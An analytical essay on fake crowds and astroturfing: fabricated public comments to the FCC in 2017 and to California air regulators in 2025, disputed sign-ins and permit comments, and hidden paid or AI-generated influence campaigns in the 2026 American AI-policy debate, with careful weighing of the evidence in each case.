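None of these chatbots told anyone what other people believe. They gave arguments, and an argument is equally good whether one person makes it or fifty do. Apparent numbers are information about what other people think, and may come with no reasons at all, like the votes on the news site. So neither the 21-point result nor the 1-point result shows how much fake crowds sway people.

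The two kinds of influence also grow differently. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could deliver, and a longer conversation leaves room for more. The influence of numbers seems to level off sooner. Five agents had no more influence than three, and posts from a single expert stopped adding influence after about four, though posts from different experts continued to.

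Exposing the fraud also affects the headcount and the argument differently. If forty accounts argue that AI systems have never hurt anyone, and all forty turn out to be run by one operator, readers should ignore the headcount, but they can still check the argument, which is as strong or weak as before. The effect of five minutes on the Princeton students gives reason to doubt that readers will ignore the headcount.

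An AI swarm can combine many voices with many arguments by giving each account a different argument. To find out which of the two influences people, an experimenter would need to show some people forty arguments from one account and others the same forty from forty accounts. Song and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison and found that the number of voices mattered.

### From the laboratory to a real feed

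The effect on perceived opinion is the most dependable of the three. It appeared in all six of Weaver's experiments and again with Zerback's fake comments, although Weaver's experiments relied on students and fairly obscure topics. Effects on people's own beliefs appear reliably within minutes when the topic is unfamiliar. Experimenters therefore favor topics like the Japanese economy and genetically modified crops, so their results probably overstate the effect on topics where people have made up their minds. AI falls in between, because most Americans have an opinion on it but many change theirs within months.

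How long the effects last depends on their type. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which a chatbot praised social media to people who had agreed to discuss it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. For perceived opinion, the best evidence is the German experiment with genuine climate polls, where a small effect on people's guesses about others' opinions remained after two weeks. A fake vote can keep influencing new readers after the first person it influenced has forgotten it, because each new reader sees the current score.

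Laboratory threads differ most from real ones in the share of people who read the comments, because experimenters make sure that everyone sees the fake ones. In a survey by Donati and Song, 86% of American adults said they at least sometimes read comments on social media, but in their Facebook experiment only about 3 users in 1,000 clicked to expand the post, which they had to do to read the comments. (People probably scroll past an organisation's advertisement faster than past a friend's post.) If a million people scrolled past a post about AI risk, 3,000 of them opened the comments, and fake comments moved each reader's guess about public opinion by 9 points, as Jim's repetition did, the average guess across the million would move by 0.03 points.

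That arithmetic treats all readers as equal, but a thread with 3,000 readers might include a reporter looking for the public mood, or an aide to a legislator. It also leaves out the platform's ranking software, which may show a post to more people because the comments under it drew clicks. None of these experiments tested specialists on a question in their own field, so they offer little guidance on whether a fake majority could sway AI researchers. Researchers know their colleagues better than the students knew New Jersey homeowners, but the 2022 survey found that they misjudged each other's views on several questions too.

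Fake messages are probably more effective when someone has a duty to read them, as a government agency's staff do when the agency invites the public to comment on a proposed rule.

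## Fake public comments: net neutrality in 2017 and Southern California air rules in 2025

Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment. One engineer's letter can rightly count for more than a thousand complaints, because comments aren't votes. But staff have to deal with every comment, and a large number on one side gives officials an impression of what the public wants. Campaigns exploited this on a huge scale in Washington in 2017, and apparently on a much smaller one in Los Angeles in 2025.

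### Eighteen million fakes

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all online content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules to enforce it in 2015, and in 2017, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, it moved to repeal them. More than 22 million comments came in, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated, and in 2021 her office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, lists three sources:

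| Source | Position on repeal | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign that the broadband industry funded | For | more than 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against | more than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified, many with mailing addresses abroad | Against | more than 1.6 million |

So more of the fakes opposed the repeal (about 9.3 million) than supported it, although the headline of Arbel's story mentioned only the industry.

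The industry's money came from Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. It spent $4.2 million, and according to its internal documents, the aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes an email in which an industry executive, a former FCC chairman, wanted Pai to be able to talk about how many comments supported him.

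The campaign against net neutrality hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect consumers' contact details in exchange for rewards such as cheap children's films or samples of male enhancement products. The firms were supposed to ask people to join the campaign alongside these offers. According to Insurance Journal (2023), nearly all of them made up the responses instead. They copied names and addresses they already had, and one firm used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. Two of the firms, LCX and Lead ID, each invented responses for 1.5 million consumers.

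James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law, but it criticised them for ignoring warning signs and hiding their role. Six marketing firms paid about $5 million in settlements, more than the industry had spent on the campaign. Investigators also traced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings to the industry's lead generators, along with more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to officials around the country.

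### What people wrote in their own words

A few weeks before the commission voted for repeal in December 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao tried to work out what the real commenters thought. He described his analysis in HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017). He first removed exact duplicates, which cut the 22 million comments to just under 3 million different texts. Then he turned each text into a list of numbers representing the average meaning of its words, and grouped the texts whose numbers were close together.

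The largest group in favour of repeal contained 1.3 million comments, almost all worded differently, which made the same argument in the same stilted tone. A program had filled in a template, picking one of several synonyms for each phrase. Thirteen phrases with three alternatives each are enough to produce 1.6 million different comments. A search for repeated sentences would have missed these comments.

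After Kao removed the duplicates and the groups, fewer than 800,000 comments were left. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found three that clearly favoured repeal, so he estimated that 99.7% of these comments wanted to keep the rules. Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, matched 646,041 of them to congressional districts and found strong support for the rules in both Republican and Democratic districts.

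The 99.7% does not measure public opinion, because people who write their own letter to a regulator care far more than most, and Kao's method also discarded everyone who had honestly signed a form letter. Kao had once clerked for a commissioner who championed net neutrality, but he published his data and code so that others could check the result. He found about 8.6 million comments for repeal in the whole docket, and the attorney general's office later identified 8.5 million fakes on that side. The two used different methods, so the small difference means little. If both counts are roughly right, hardly any of the comments for repeal were genuine, and an official who took the docket at face value would have seen nearly 40% support for repeal.

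The fake comments supporting repeal can't have done much to persuade Pai, who already wanted it, but they were useful for making repeal look popular to other people. They may also have helped him by discrediting the record, since Kao complained that the commission's majority treated its irregularities as a reason to disregard public opinion. Fakes opposing repeal contributed to this liar's dividend as much as fakes supporting repeal did, so the 19-year-old's 7.7 million comments may well have hurt the side they were meant to help.

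### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric models, up to 90% by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Opponents objected to the cost of new appliances and rewiring.

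Items on the board's agenda usually draw a handful of comments. This one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, sent through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and has called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, confirmed this from public records and with district staff. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Co., which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid or how much.

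CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the method in a trade magazine as aggressive outreach to more than half a million people in the region who were in the company's database. If each message came from a different person who had agreed to it, about 4% of the people contacted responded.

The district's staff had doubts about the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that they contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. A district spokeswoman correctly said this was too few to judge the whole batch. Even if the five were a random draw, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone who finds their name on a stranger's letter has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending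 it. The share of fakes in the sample could be as low as 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had written their emails, or as high as 99%, if none had.

Staff also noticed an email thanking the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, but a platform that sends letters for real users could produce the same pattern. A case from North Carolina is more damaging to the company. Two county commissioners there replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent in a campaign that involved CiviClick, and the constituents who received the replies had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

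Clevinger has since denied using AI in the Southern California campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI, so "AI-Generated" in the reprint's headline goes further than the evidence. Klink replied that the district had done a poor job of explaining the cost of the rules, and that his campaign had informed residents and made it easy for them to contact the board. This would be a good answer for the two people who confirmed their emails, but it doesn't explain the other three.

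In the San Francisco Bay Area, air regulators received similar emails through a different platform, Speak4, and ten supposed senders denied writing them. The known funding for the opposition there includes $150,000 that Chevron gave to one group, which claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying the rules (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*).

### Did the emails decide the vote?

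The board rejected the rules 7–5. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, members then voted 7–4 to consider milder options, citing costs and the strain on the electric grid.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink went further in a sponsored article advertising the campaign he had run, saying that the platform "made the ultimate difference". Planning Magazine later stated as fact that the emails had swayed the board.

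The board faced many other pressures. The day before the vote, a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the rules passed, and LAist reports that some members cited this as one reason they voted no. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. In Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, directors who opposed the rules cited a $7 billion cost and more than 250 people who "spoke out against" them. The Los Angeles Times put the total attendance at about 250, including supporters of the rules. So these directors seem to have overestimated the opposition in the room, and not because of fake comments.

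One changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, which presumably would not have passed the rules. The emails therefore decided the outcome only if they changed the minds of at least two of the seven members who voted no. Showing that would take evidence of what those members believed residents wanted before the emails arrived, and of how they would have voted without them. The 20,000 emails quite plausibly influenced at least one member of a board used to receiving five. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked for an investigation, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

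### Cost, detection and the people whose names appear

The broadband industry paid about 50 cents per comment in 2017. At that price, 20,000 comments would cost $10,000, a tiny sum compared with what gas companies and appliance makers had at stake. The South Coast campaign was about one four-hundredth the size of the broadband industry's, but it may have mattered more because the air district usually gets so few comments and the vote was close. Most public bodies are closer to the air district than to the FCC in the number of comments they usually get.

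The fake comments from 2017 were easy to spot once somebody looked, because most repeated the same text and the rest followed a template. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. Such comments would be much harder to sort into groups, as Kao did.

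The remaining method is to ask the supposed senders, which doesn't depend on the comments' wording. HackerNoon's *We are uncovering more fake pro-repeal net neutrality comments* describes how volunteers did this in 2017 too, by emailing commenters who had left an address. Response rates differed hugely between campaigns. At the Southern California rate, the air district would have had to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies.

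The harm to people whose names are used is much the same in both cases. One comment supporting repeal in 2017 bore the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Another New Yorker whose name was used, quoted by Law&Crime, called the discovery "terrifying" and wondered what other false statements were circulating under the same name. A public docket records a position under a person's name, where an employer or neighbour can find it. Three people are confirmed to have had their names misused in the South Coast case, compared with millions in 2017.

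### Washington State and the word "bots"

In February 2026, Washington State's legislature held hearings on a bill to create an income tax on millionaires. People can sign in online before a hearing as "pro" or "con". FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* found 130,000 people on the sign-in list for one House hearing, and The Spokesman-Review cited a Republican count of more than 100,000 against the bill.

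Nearly 200 people contacted Representative Berg about false sign-ins, and staff searched the list for duplicate names. Senator Victoria Hunt, one of the bill's sponsors, found that somebody had signed her in as an opponent. Invest in Washington Now, which campaigns for taxes of this kind, claimed there were tens of thousands of duplicates, according to GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition*. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first to use an AI-backed system.

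But a sign-in is little more than a name and a position, which leaves an AI hardly any text to write. Someone with a list of names could have added the false ones in an afternoon. Some duplicates may also be people who clicked twice or who share a name. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus's *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* rejected the talk of bots, pointed to the legislature's safeguards and attributed the total to the party's own call to sign in. Thousands of real opponents may have answered that call while somebody else padded the list. Even if half of the 100,000 were false, the remaining 50,000 would beat the previous year's record of about 45,000.

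Blaming "bots" lets supporters of the tax dismiss real opponents along with fake ones. It would be just as wrong to count the sign-ins as votes. They mostly show how well interest groups can organise their members, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular*.

### An AI data center's air permit

Similar disputes have arisen in a consultation on AI infrastructure. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center development in southern New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, needs an air permit from the state. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, interviewed three people who had met canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts at petrol stations and grocery stores. All three said they had voiced doubts or opposition. They had given the canvassers an email address, and soon afterwards each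 got a message thanking them for a public comment. The comment was a form letter supporting the project, with their name at the bottom.

On July 3, someone also submitted supportive comments in the name of an Albuquerque city councilor who opposes the project, according to the City of Albuquerque's *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (2026).

Oracle said its canvassers let people decide for themselves whether to comment. It later added that the disputed submissions it had finished reviewing came from real residents who shared a name with somebody else. Such mix-ups can happen with any check that only compares names, but they can't explain what happened to the three residents, who got their thank-you messages at the addresses they had given.

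By August the state's environment department had heard of about 42 possibly fraudulent comments out of more than 17,500, as Source NM's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then analysed the whole docket, and the problem looked far larger. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*, gives the results:

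- About 60% of the comments were the same supportive form letter. They came from some 9,000 internet addresses, and most listed phone numbers from outside the state.
- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials told Torrez that they had not authorised them.

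Together the first two groups could make up about 85% of the docket. Torrez wrote that his analysis didn't establish who was responsible or what they intended, and some of the patterns have innocent explanations. An environmental group that collects comments on its website and forwards them would also send thousands from one address. Oracle says its own portal forwarded hundreds of comments against the project. Still, there were only 42 complaints and thousands of suspect comments, which shows that an agency learns little if it waits for people to notice comments filed under their names.

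This consultation was about emissions from a power supply, so it is not direct evidence about attempts to fake opinion on catastrophic risk. Companies and campaigners would use the same kinds of portal, though, if an agency asked for comments on that risk.

### Where help ends and fabrication begins

Someone who asks a chatbot to write to the air district about their heating bill, reads the letter and sends it has made a genuine comment. So has someone who sends a form letter they agree with. Neither wrote the words, but both decided to comment, chose their side and knew what would go out under their name. If any of these is missing, the comment is fabricated, even if the name is real. The people in New Mexico had talked to a canvasser and given an email address, but they had not chosen to comment, and the letters took the opposite side.

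Some comments are harder to classify as fake. If the 2017 campaign had worked as its organisers described, with consumers ticking a box while claiming a free sample, the names would have been real but the consent weak. A database of "advocates" who once agreed to support a cause raises a similar question, because someone who agreed to hear about energy prices hasn't authorised a letter about water heaters. The safest test is whether the person would have agreed to send the letter if they had seen it first.

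AI raises a problem that form letters did not. Suppose 20,000 people agree to send a letter, and software rewrites each copy so that no two look alike. The opinions are real, but an official who sees the letters will think that 20,000 people worked out their own reasons, when they only pressed a button. In the terms of the cascade models, the official will count copies as independent evidence. If the software also invents a child with asthma or a recent rent increase, the letter contains a false statement that its sender may never have noticed. An undisguised form letter is less misleading than either, since anyone can see that the senders shared a source.

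A letter campaign should disclose its sponsor and use only the names of people who agreed to sign, and meeting one requirement doesn't excuse failing the other. This applies equally to an AI company that drafts letters against a safety rule and a campaign group that drafts letters in favour of one. Either may write every word, as long as the people who sign have read the letter and want to send it.

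## Hidden accounts and paid messages in the American AI debate of 2026

In 2026, American reporters and campaigners exposed several hidden campaigns that, unlike the fake comments on internet rules and gas heaters, concerned AI risk. Most were linked, with varying certainty, to one political network.

The network's main organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that fights most AI regulation. When it launched in August 2025 under the strategists Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, Fortune (2025) reported that it would also counter arguments for regulation from well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its donors include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that the company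 neither funds nor directs the group. A sister nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

Most of the people who exposed the campaigns oppose this network. Model Republic, which published much of the evidence, belongs to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that criticises AI companies and that Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety organisation. The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, wrote several of the investigations and says an anonymous account from the same network attacked him personally. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. The newsletter Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is funded by philanthropic grants. These groups sometimes claim more in their headlines than they can prove, but some of their evidence is very good.

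### A reporter who didn't exist

In February 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. Chen worked for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and wanted a response for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. In April, Chen also emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the message looked odd and passed it to Johnston.

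In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports that he could find no trace of Chen. He ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified 65 as fully AI-generated, 26 as partly AI-generated and 3 as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's code, which anyone could read in a browser, is better evidence. It included a "Generate Story Draft" button and fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Timestamps showed that the editorial review of a typical article took 44 seconds. Acutus published 42 of the articles even though its software had marked them as needing revision.

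The evidence on who ran the site is weaker. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, the president of a Republican public relations firm, had written or reposted two of them. Hynes's firm lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. But Hynes's firm has other clients, and only about 15% of the site's articles were about AI, while others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connections "not a smoking gun".

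Leading the Future's reply strengthened the link between the super PAC and Acutus, the fake newsroom. The group said that it had never heard of Acutus, that an outside vendor seemed to have used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This doesn't show that OpenAI was involved, although PauseAI wrote that the trail appeared to lead back to the company.

Four links on X suggest very few readers, but the site may have had other uses. Its files invited the crawlers that collect text for AI models and included a summary for those models that described the site as "independent journalism". A chatbot could therefore have repeated an Acutus story to people who had never visited the site, though nobody has shown that this happened.

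Acutus could also put pressure on critics even if nobody read it. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. For the article, Acutus emailed every organisation on the client list of Sherman's video business to ask whether it would keep working with him. According to the article, one said privately that it no longer did. The emails may not have been the reason, but a critic who hears of such a case has one more reason to stay quiet, which would change what people are willing to say without changing what they believe.

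### Mothers, TikTok and China

A marketing agency recruiting influencers for Build American AI approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers. She described the offer in WIRED in May, and The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) reprints parts of her article. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat of Chinese AI. The sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

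The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family life. A briefing document then set out plans to add male lifestyle influencers and left-leaning political commentators. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. She and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, a group with close ties to the AI industry's super PAC. Neither influencer answered WIRED's questions. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given Build American AI no "funding or any other support".

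These were real people with hidden sponsors. The script did not mention AI risk, but it gave viewers a reason to accept more of it, since a country that is losing a race has less time for safety tests. The words "I just learned" are the deceptive part, because they lead a viewer to think that a mother much like herself looked into the subject and reached her own conclusion. If ten mothers say something similar, she may count ten independent opinions, even though one organisation wrote the message for all of them. Nobody has published the campaign's total number of views.

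### Half a million names

Build American AI has also pointed to more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in Google's and Meta's advertising data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking for people's contact details. The ads had 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026. If nearly all the names came from the ads, each name cost about a dollar, twice what the broadband industry paid for a comment in 2017. Leading the Future's leaders have since told the news outlet Punchbowl that the list has close to a million names.

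No one has accused the group of inventing these people, but a signature on its list is weak evidence of what the signer wants. Some of the ads asked for help to "beat China". Another said that "Congress must act now", which someone who wants strict rules for AI companies would also support. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer could find on the group's website was in a letter for supporters to send to legislators, which called for clearing away "unnecessary regulations". Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so the list may well include many people who disagree with the group that cites them.

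Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions. Brad Carson, who co-leads a rival group called Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware", a term for software that is announced but never delivered. Transformer also criticised Public First Action for saying it is fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

A list like this can be politically useful even if few of the people on it ever do anything. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, an alliance created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto could point to ordinary supporters when the public might otherwise have seen only rich donors, and it gave reporters a large number to set against polls that found few voters cared about crypto. Half a million people are about 0.2% of American adults, but headlines that cite the number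 rarely mention that share.

### A fake extremist

In June, Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and shared a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Obsolete, a newsletter that is very critical of OpenAI, reports that "John Doomer" also predicted an AI apocalypse within twelve months and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems.

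The dryer lint suggests that whoever ran the account may have meant it as a parody. Readers who took it for a joke would not have been misled about people who worry about AI, but anyone who took it seriously would have thought that some of these people were close to violence.

Reports of this case differ on how closely the accounts were linked to the super PAC. Obsolete writes that Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to both accounts, while The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes a network of accounts "tied to people connected to" Leading the Future. The headline's claim that the super PAC funded calls for violence is much stronger than that description. The Tech Oversight Project also says that the super PAC's affiliates, including Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon, did almost all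 the work of spreading the network's posts. Neither publication quotes a reply from Build American AI about the accounts.

"John Doomer" is an unusual fake account because it made alarm about AI look more common while probably serving those who want less of it. The forty fake commenters in the first section were meant to change how many people seemed worried, but this account could change what worried people seemed to be like. Someone with a mild concern about AI might then keep it private to avoid looking like a fanatic. The account also shows that the position a fake message takes is a poor guide to who is behind it.

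### One company's links

The best-documented of these campaigns came to light in November. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell reports that more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Almost none disclosed the payments. The money appears to have come through Urban Legend, a firm that pays influencers to share links for its clients.

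Dowdell worked this out from the links. Clicking on one of these posts briefly took the reader to an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded the campaign and the influencer, before the article opened. Some of the destination pages carried a tag that named "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. In an old version of its terms, Urban Legend said it would pay creators for "Conversions", such as a click or a sign-up. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to join, asking "Wanna be a paid influencer?"

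Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts that used these links, though most had nothing to do with AI. Most of the AI campaigns either defended the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China, including sales by Nvidia, or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Some of the articles had probably also been bought, since Trending Politics had filed four of its five under "Sponsored". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser.

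The evidence for payment is strong because it doesn't depend on what anybody wrote. The evidence on who paid is much weaker, and Dowdell rightly poses this as a question in the title. Urban Legend works for many clients, sometimes with conflicting aims, and it would be strange if a network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund paid for attacks on OpenAI. Several clients with different interests therefore seem more likely than one. Urban Legend declined to comment. The headline of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, is firmer than the summary below it, which says "allegedly".

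Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. If someone paid for the other campaigns, someone probably paid for these too, and their readers had the same right to know.

These influencers are real people, and many probably agreed with what they shared, but the debate over Nvidia also included fake accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces one network, which defended Nvidia's chief executive during a spy scandal, to an Israeli influence operation.

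### September 2026

These campaigns were small compared with the attention Jacob Coxon drew on September 8, when he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI had drawn. The count was only 173 million on September 25, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

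Critics soon suggested that the whole thing was a publicity campaign. Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image." This is a good argument that nobody bought the views, but it doesn't show that nobody helped. The view count also includes critics and people scrolling past, so it measures attention rather than agreement.

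A more specific charge came from Pirate Wires, a publication whose founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the publication's summary to a conservative forum. The conservative site RedState repeated the story under a headline about "receipts" (Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*), though the claims came from unnamed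 sources.

If the report is accurate, Coxon misled people about having help, and they could fairly trust him a little less, but that would not make him a fake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, which is the opposite of being paid to speak. The claim about Soares matters more for what people think others believe, because viewers who saw two people raise the alarm in the same week might have thought they were acting separately. The two could still have formed their views independently, even if they coordinated the timing.

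### The backlash and the ten thousand posts

Within days, a wave of posts attacked people who warn about AI. Some called them a cult, and others called them front men for the left or for the AI companies. President Trump spent September 14 calling AI risk a hoax on his own social network and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

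Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out how much of this was organised. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, is a "doomer cult". Another targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a third was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine existed before September and spiked after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Amodei calling for slower development.

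Johnston concluded that the discourse came "in large part" from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He also found that many posts came from commentators with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think talk of extinction is marketing for AI companies.

A keyword search can show that industry-linked accounts took part in the backlash, but not what share of it they made up. Suppose people wrote 100,000 hostile posts in those weeks, and Johnston's search found 10,000, of which 6,000 came from organised accounts. The organised share of the posts he collected would be 60%, but the share of all hostile posts could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the posts he missed were organised, to 96%, if all of them were.

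The posts that a search misses probably differ from the ones it finds. Johnston chose keywords for arguments he already knew, and professional commentators tend to make these arguments in standard phrases. Somebody who wrote "what a load of rubbish" under Coxon's thread would not be in the collection. Accounts that post many times a day are also easier to find than people who post once.

The September spike doesn't prove coordination either. Everyone who disagreed with Coxon heard about him at the same time, so public anger and a paid campaign would both have produced a sharp rise. And many of the people behind the linked accounts weren't hiding anything. Readers can take into account the obvious interest of an Andreessen Horowitz investor who attacks regulation under their own name, and they wouldn't take President Trump's posts for spontaneous public opinion.

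A better study would draw a random sample of all posts about Coxon, for and against, and look for traces of payment such as Urban Legend's links. It would have to examine the supportive posts as carefully as the critical ones, because public relations firms and funded nonprofits on the safety side probably posted more than usual that week too.

### The charge that the worry is fake

Some of the industry's defenders say that its critics are the ones astroturfing. In November 2025, David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network of effective altruist donors including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

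Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes the same charge in more detail. The foundation campaigns against what it sees as online censorship, and its founder, Mike Benz, served in the State Department under Trump. The report describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety organisations publish alarming results, and philanthropists subsidise the journalists who report them. The public then demands more testing and regulation, which gives the testers more power. Some investors in AI companies also fund the organisations that assess those companies.

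Parts of the article rely on guilt by association. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests. But the description of the money is largely fair, and Johnston himself accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk. Transformer is an example of subsidised journalism. Both sides also spend money on politics. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action and Amodei gave $1 million to a related super PAC.

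If one foundation pays a tester, a reporter and an advocate, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people. They may all be sincere, but the foundation chose them, and it probably didn't choose people who think the risk is small. If 30 of 100 researchers are worried and a donor pays 20 of those 30 to speak full time, an outsider who hears mostly from them will overestimate how common worry is, even though every speaker is real and nobody has changed their mind. When industry money gives confident researchers a platform, outsiders underestimate how common worry is for the same reason.

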